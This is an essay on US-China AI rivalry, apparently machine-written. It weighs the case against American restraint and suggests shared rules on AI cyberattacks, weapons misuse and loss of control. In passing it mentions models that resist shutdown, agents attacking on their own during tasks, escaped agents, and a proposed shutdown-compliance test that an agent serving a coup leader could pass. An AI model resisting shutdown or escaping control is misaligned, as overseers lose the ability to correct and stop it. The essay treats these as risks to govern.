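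The argument holds only if China will not slow down, a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of going fast, and the United States would lose its lead by showing restraint. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and the three were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 34%.

**China will not slow down.** The best evidence is that Beijing rejected Amodei's plan in September. Even Framework 3.0, which describes models that resist shutdown, calls promoting innovation the "first priority". Nothing the leadership has published suggests that it would hold back a Chinese laboratory while American ones carried on.

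The Chinese government has already slowed its AI industry once. The Cognitive Revolution reports that for about six months in 2023, regulators did not let companies launch their rivals to ChatGPT while officials wrote standards. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though the host paid for his own trip to China. He does not name the people he met there, but the delay fits the date of the 2023 measures. The regulators' main concern then was what chatbots might tell the public, so the delay shows that Beijing can restrain a whole industry over a danger it believes in, but does not show that Beijing believes loss of control is such a danger. Concordia AI also describes a report by the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, which suggested international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models in an emergency.

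China probably won't slow down alone or on Amodei's terms. Nobody has tested whether it would accept an offer that included access to chips.

**A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk.** Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and the coup paper gives that fear some support. Very fast progress might let one country dominate all others, and a one-party state has few institutions that could stop its leaders from abusing that position. Chinese models also have weaker safeguards than the best American ones, so a Chinese lead might make accidents more likely.

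In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously defeat a country with more factories, energy or allies. He also asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI powerful enough to make those advantages irrelevant. This is a serious problem for Amodei's argument, which depends on AI being strong enough to dominate the world but obedient enough to serve whoever built it.

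An American lead could also be dangerous. The Cognitive Revolution's host thinks much of the safety gap between the United States and China would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic, so it matters which American company is ahead. Forethought says a coup in the leading country, which it assumed to be the United States, could eventually give the plotters control of the rest of the world.

People will still disagree because they weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose that if the United States slowed down alone, the chance of an AI catastrophe would fall by two percentage points and the chance of a Chinese lead would rise by 20. With these invented numbers, slowing down makes sense only if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as the lead. People are more likely to think it would be if they expect extinction than if they expect an expensive accident.

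**Restraint would end the American lead.** If American developers halved their speed while Chinese developers did not, a nine-month lead would vanish in 18 months. This is the simplest argument for the assumption, and it is a good one if the two countries progress independently.

Yang Jianlei, a Beijing computing professor, writes in *Red Flag Manuscript* that China has grown used to "follower-style innovation" (跟随式创新). He says its engineers improve on other people's work, while most of the central theoretical advances in deep learning and large models came from the West. If he is right, a slowdown in the West would also slow China, though perhaps by less. Yang wants China to break this habit, so the effect may not last.

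Many precautions also slow development only a little. Anthropic's 14-day limit on using a new frontier model for AI research delays that use by about 5% of a nine-month lead. Better protection against theft would help preserve the lead, because a rival that steals a model catches up at once. The assumption is therefore a much stronger argument against a long unilateral pause than against outside evaluators or more secure test environments.

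The calm of China's leaders could be a reason for the United States to take more care. If they are calm because they are not trying to build superintelligence, American laboratories have more time to work carefully, at least until a company such as Z.ai succeeds in making AI that trains itself.

Politicians can also make the argument come true by repeating it. Qi quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans who want to slow AI development and those who don't both aim to contain China. A Chinese official who believes this will see no reason to offer restraint, and people in Washington will then treat his refusal as evidence that restraint is pointless.

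### Dangers the two governments could tackle together

Two governments can adopt the same rule while fearing different things, as long as the rule covers conduct that both can recognise. In 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American general might support this because a faulty computer could start a war, while a Chinese leader might support it because a machine could act without the party's order.

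Attacks on infrastructure are a promising subject for agreement. Chen fears foreign hackers, Amodei fears swarms of agents, and Framework 3.0 covers both. It describes attackers who give an AI orders in ordinary language, and agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. According to Martin, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that frontier AI could change cyberattack and defence within months. The two governments could share warnings without agreeing on the culprit, because a power company has to repair the same software flaw whoever finds it.

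The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to give up hacking each other. A promise to report escaped AI agents would be easier to keep than a promise not to attack with AI, because neither government wants an agent in its networks that nobody controls.

Both governments also have good reason to keep AI from helping terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that the Chinese standards committee's framework already lists this as a danger. The World Internet Conference report proposed joint limits on AI in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and missile-related fields. American laboratories already test models for some of the same abilities.

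The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese officials and researchers seem comfortable with releasing open-weight models, partly because the authorities could remove a dangerous model from China's internet and put pressure on cloud providers. But other governments could not do the same, and an epidemic that began abroad could reach China. An agreement would work better if it named pathogens and weapons rather than "terrorism" or "extremism", because "extremism" has a very broad meaning in the sample questions for testing Chinese chatbots.

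Limits on AI in conventional weapons will be harder to agree on, despite Bessent's account of the November talks. In the military part of his list, Chen wrote that whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Someone who thinks this way mainly fears having slower weapons than the enemy, so he would probably oppose a rule requiring a human decision before every drone strike.

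Any limit on frontier models would also need inspectors. In a September commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Li Yuhua discussed Amodei's comparison of limits on AI to US-Soviet arms talks. Li warned that model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification could turn American industry standards into international rules that hold China back. He called the plan a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in Chinese history where the guest risked assassination. Some of this suspicion might ease if Chinese institutions helped write the tests.

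### Agreement in words only

Both sides say they want to keep AI under control, but control can mean different things. When Yang calls for AI that is 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), he means that China should not depend on foreigners for its chips and software. Pachocki would want to know whether people could stop a model that was running on those chips, wherever the chips were made.

Xi's call for *human* control is closer to Pachocki's meaning. The Cognitive Revolution judges the cynical reading of Xi's Shanghai speech, that "loss of control" means loss of social control, to be incomplete but not wrong. English speakers also use the phrase inconsistently. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reviewed existing definitions and proposed three categories: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A joint statement that used the phrase without defining it could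 cover anything from a faulty AI customer-service agent to the end of human government.

Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing on a test that each country could run, such as whether an agent stops when its operator orders it to, even if it has the chance to disable the shutdown script. Framework 3.0 already warns of that behaviour, American safety researchers worry about it too, and the result would not depend on how anyone translated "control". But the test would not check who the operator was, so an agent that served a coup leader could pass.
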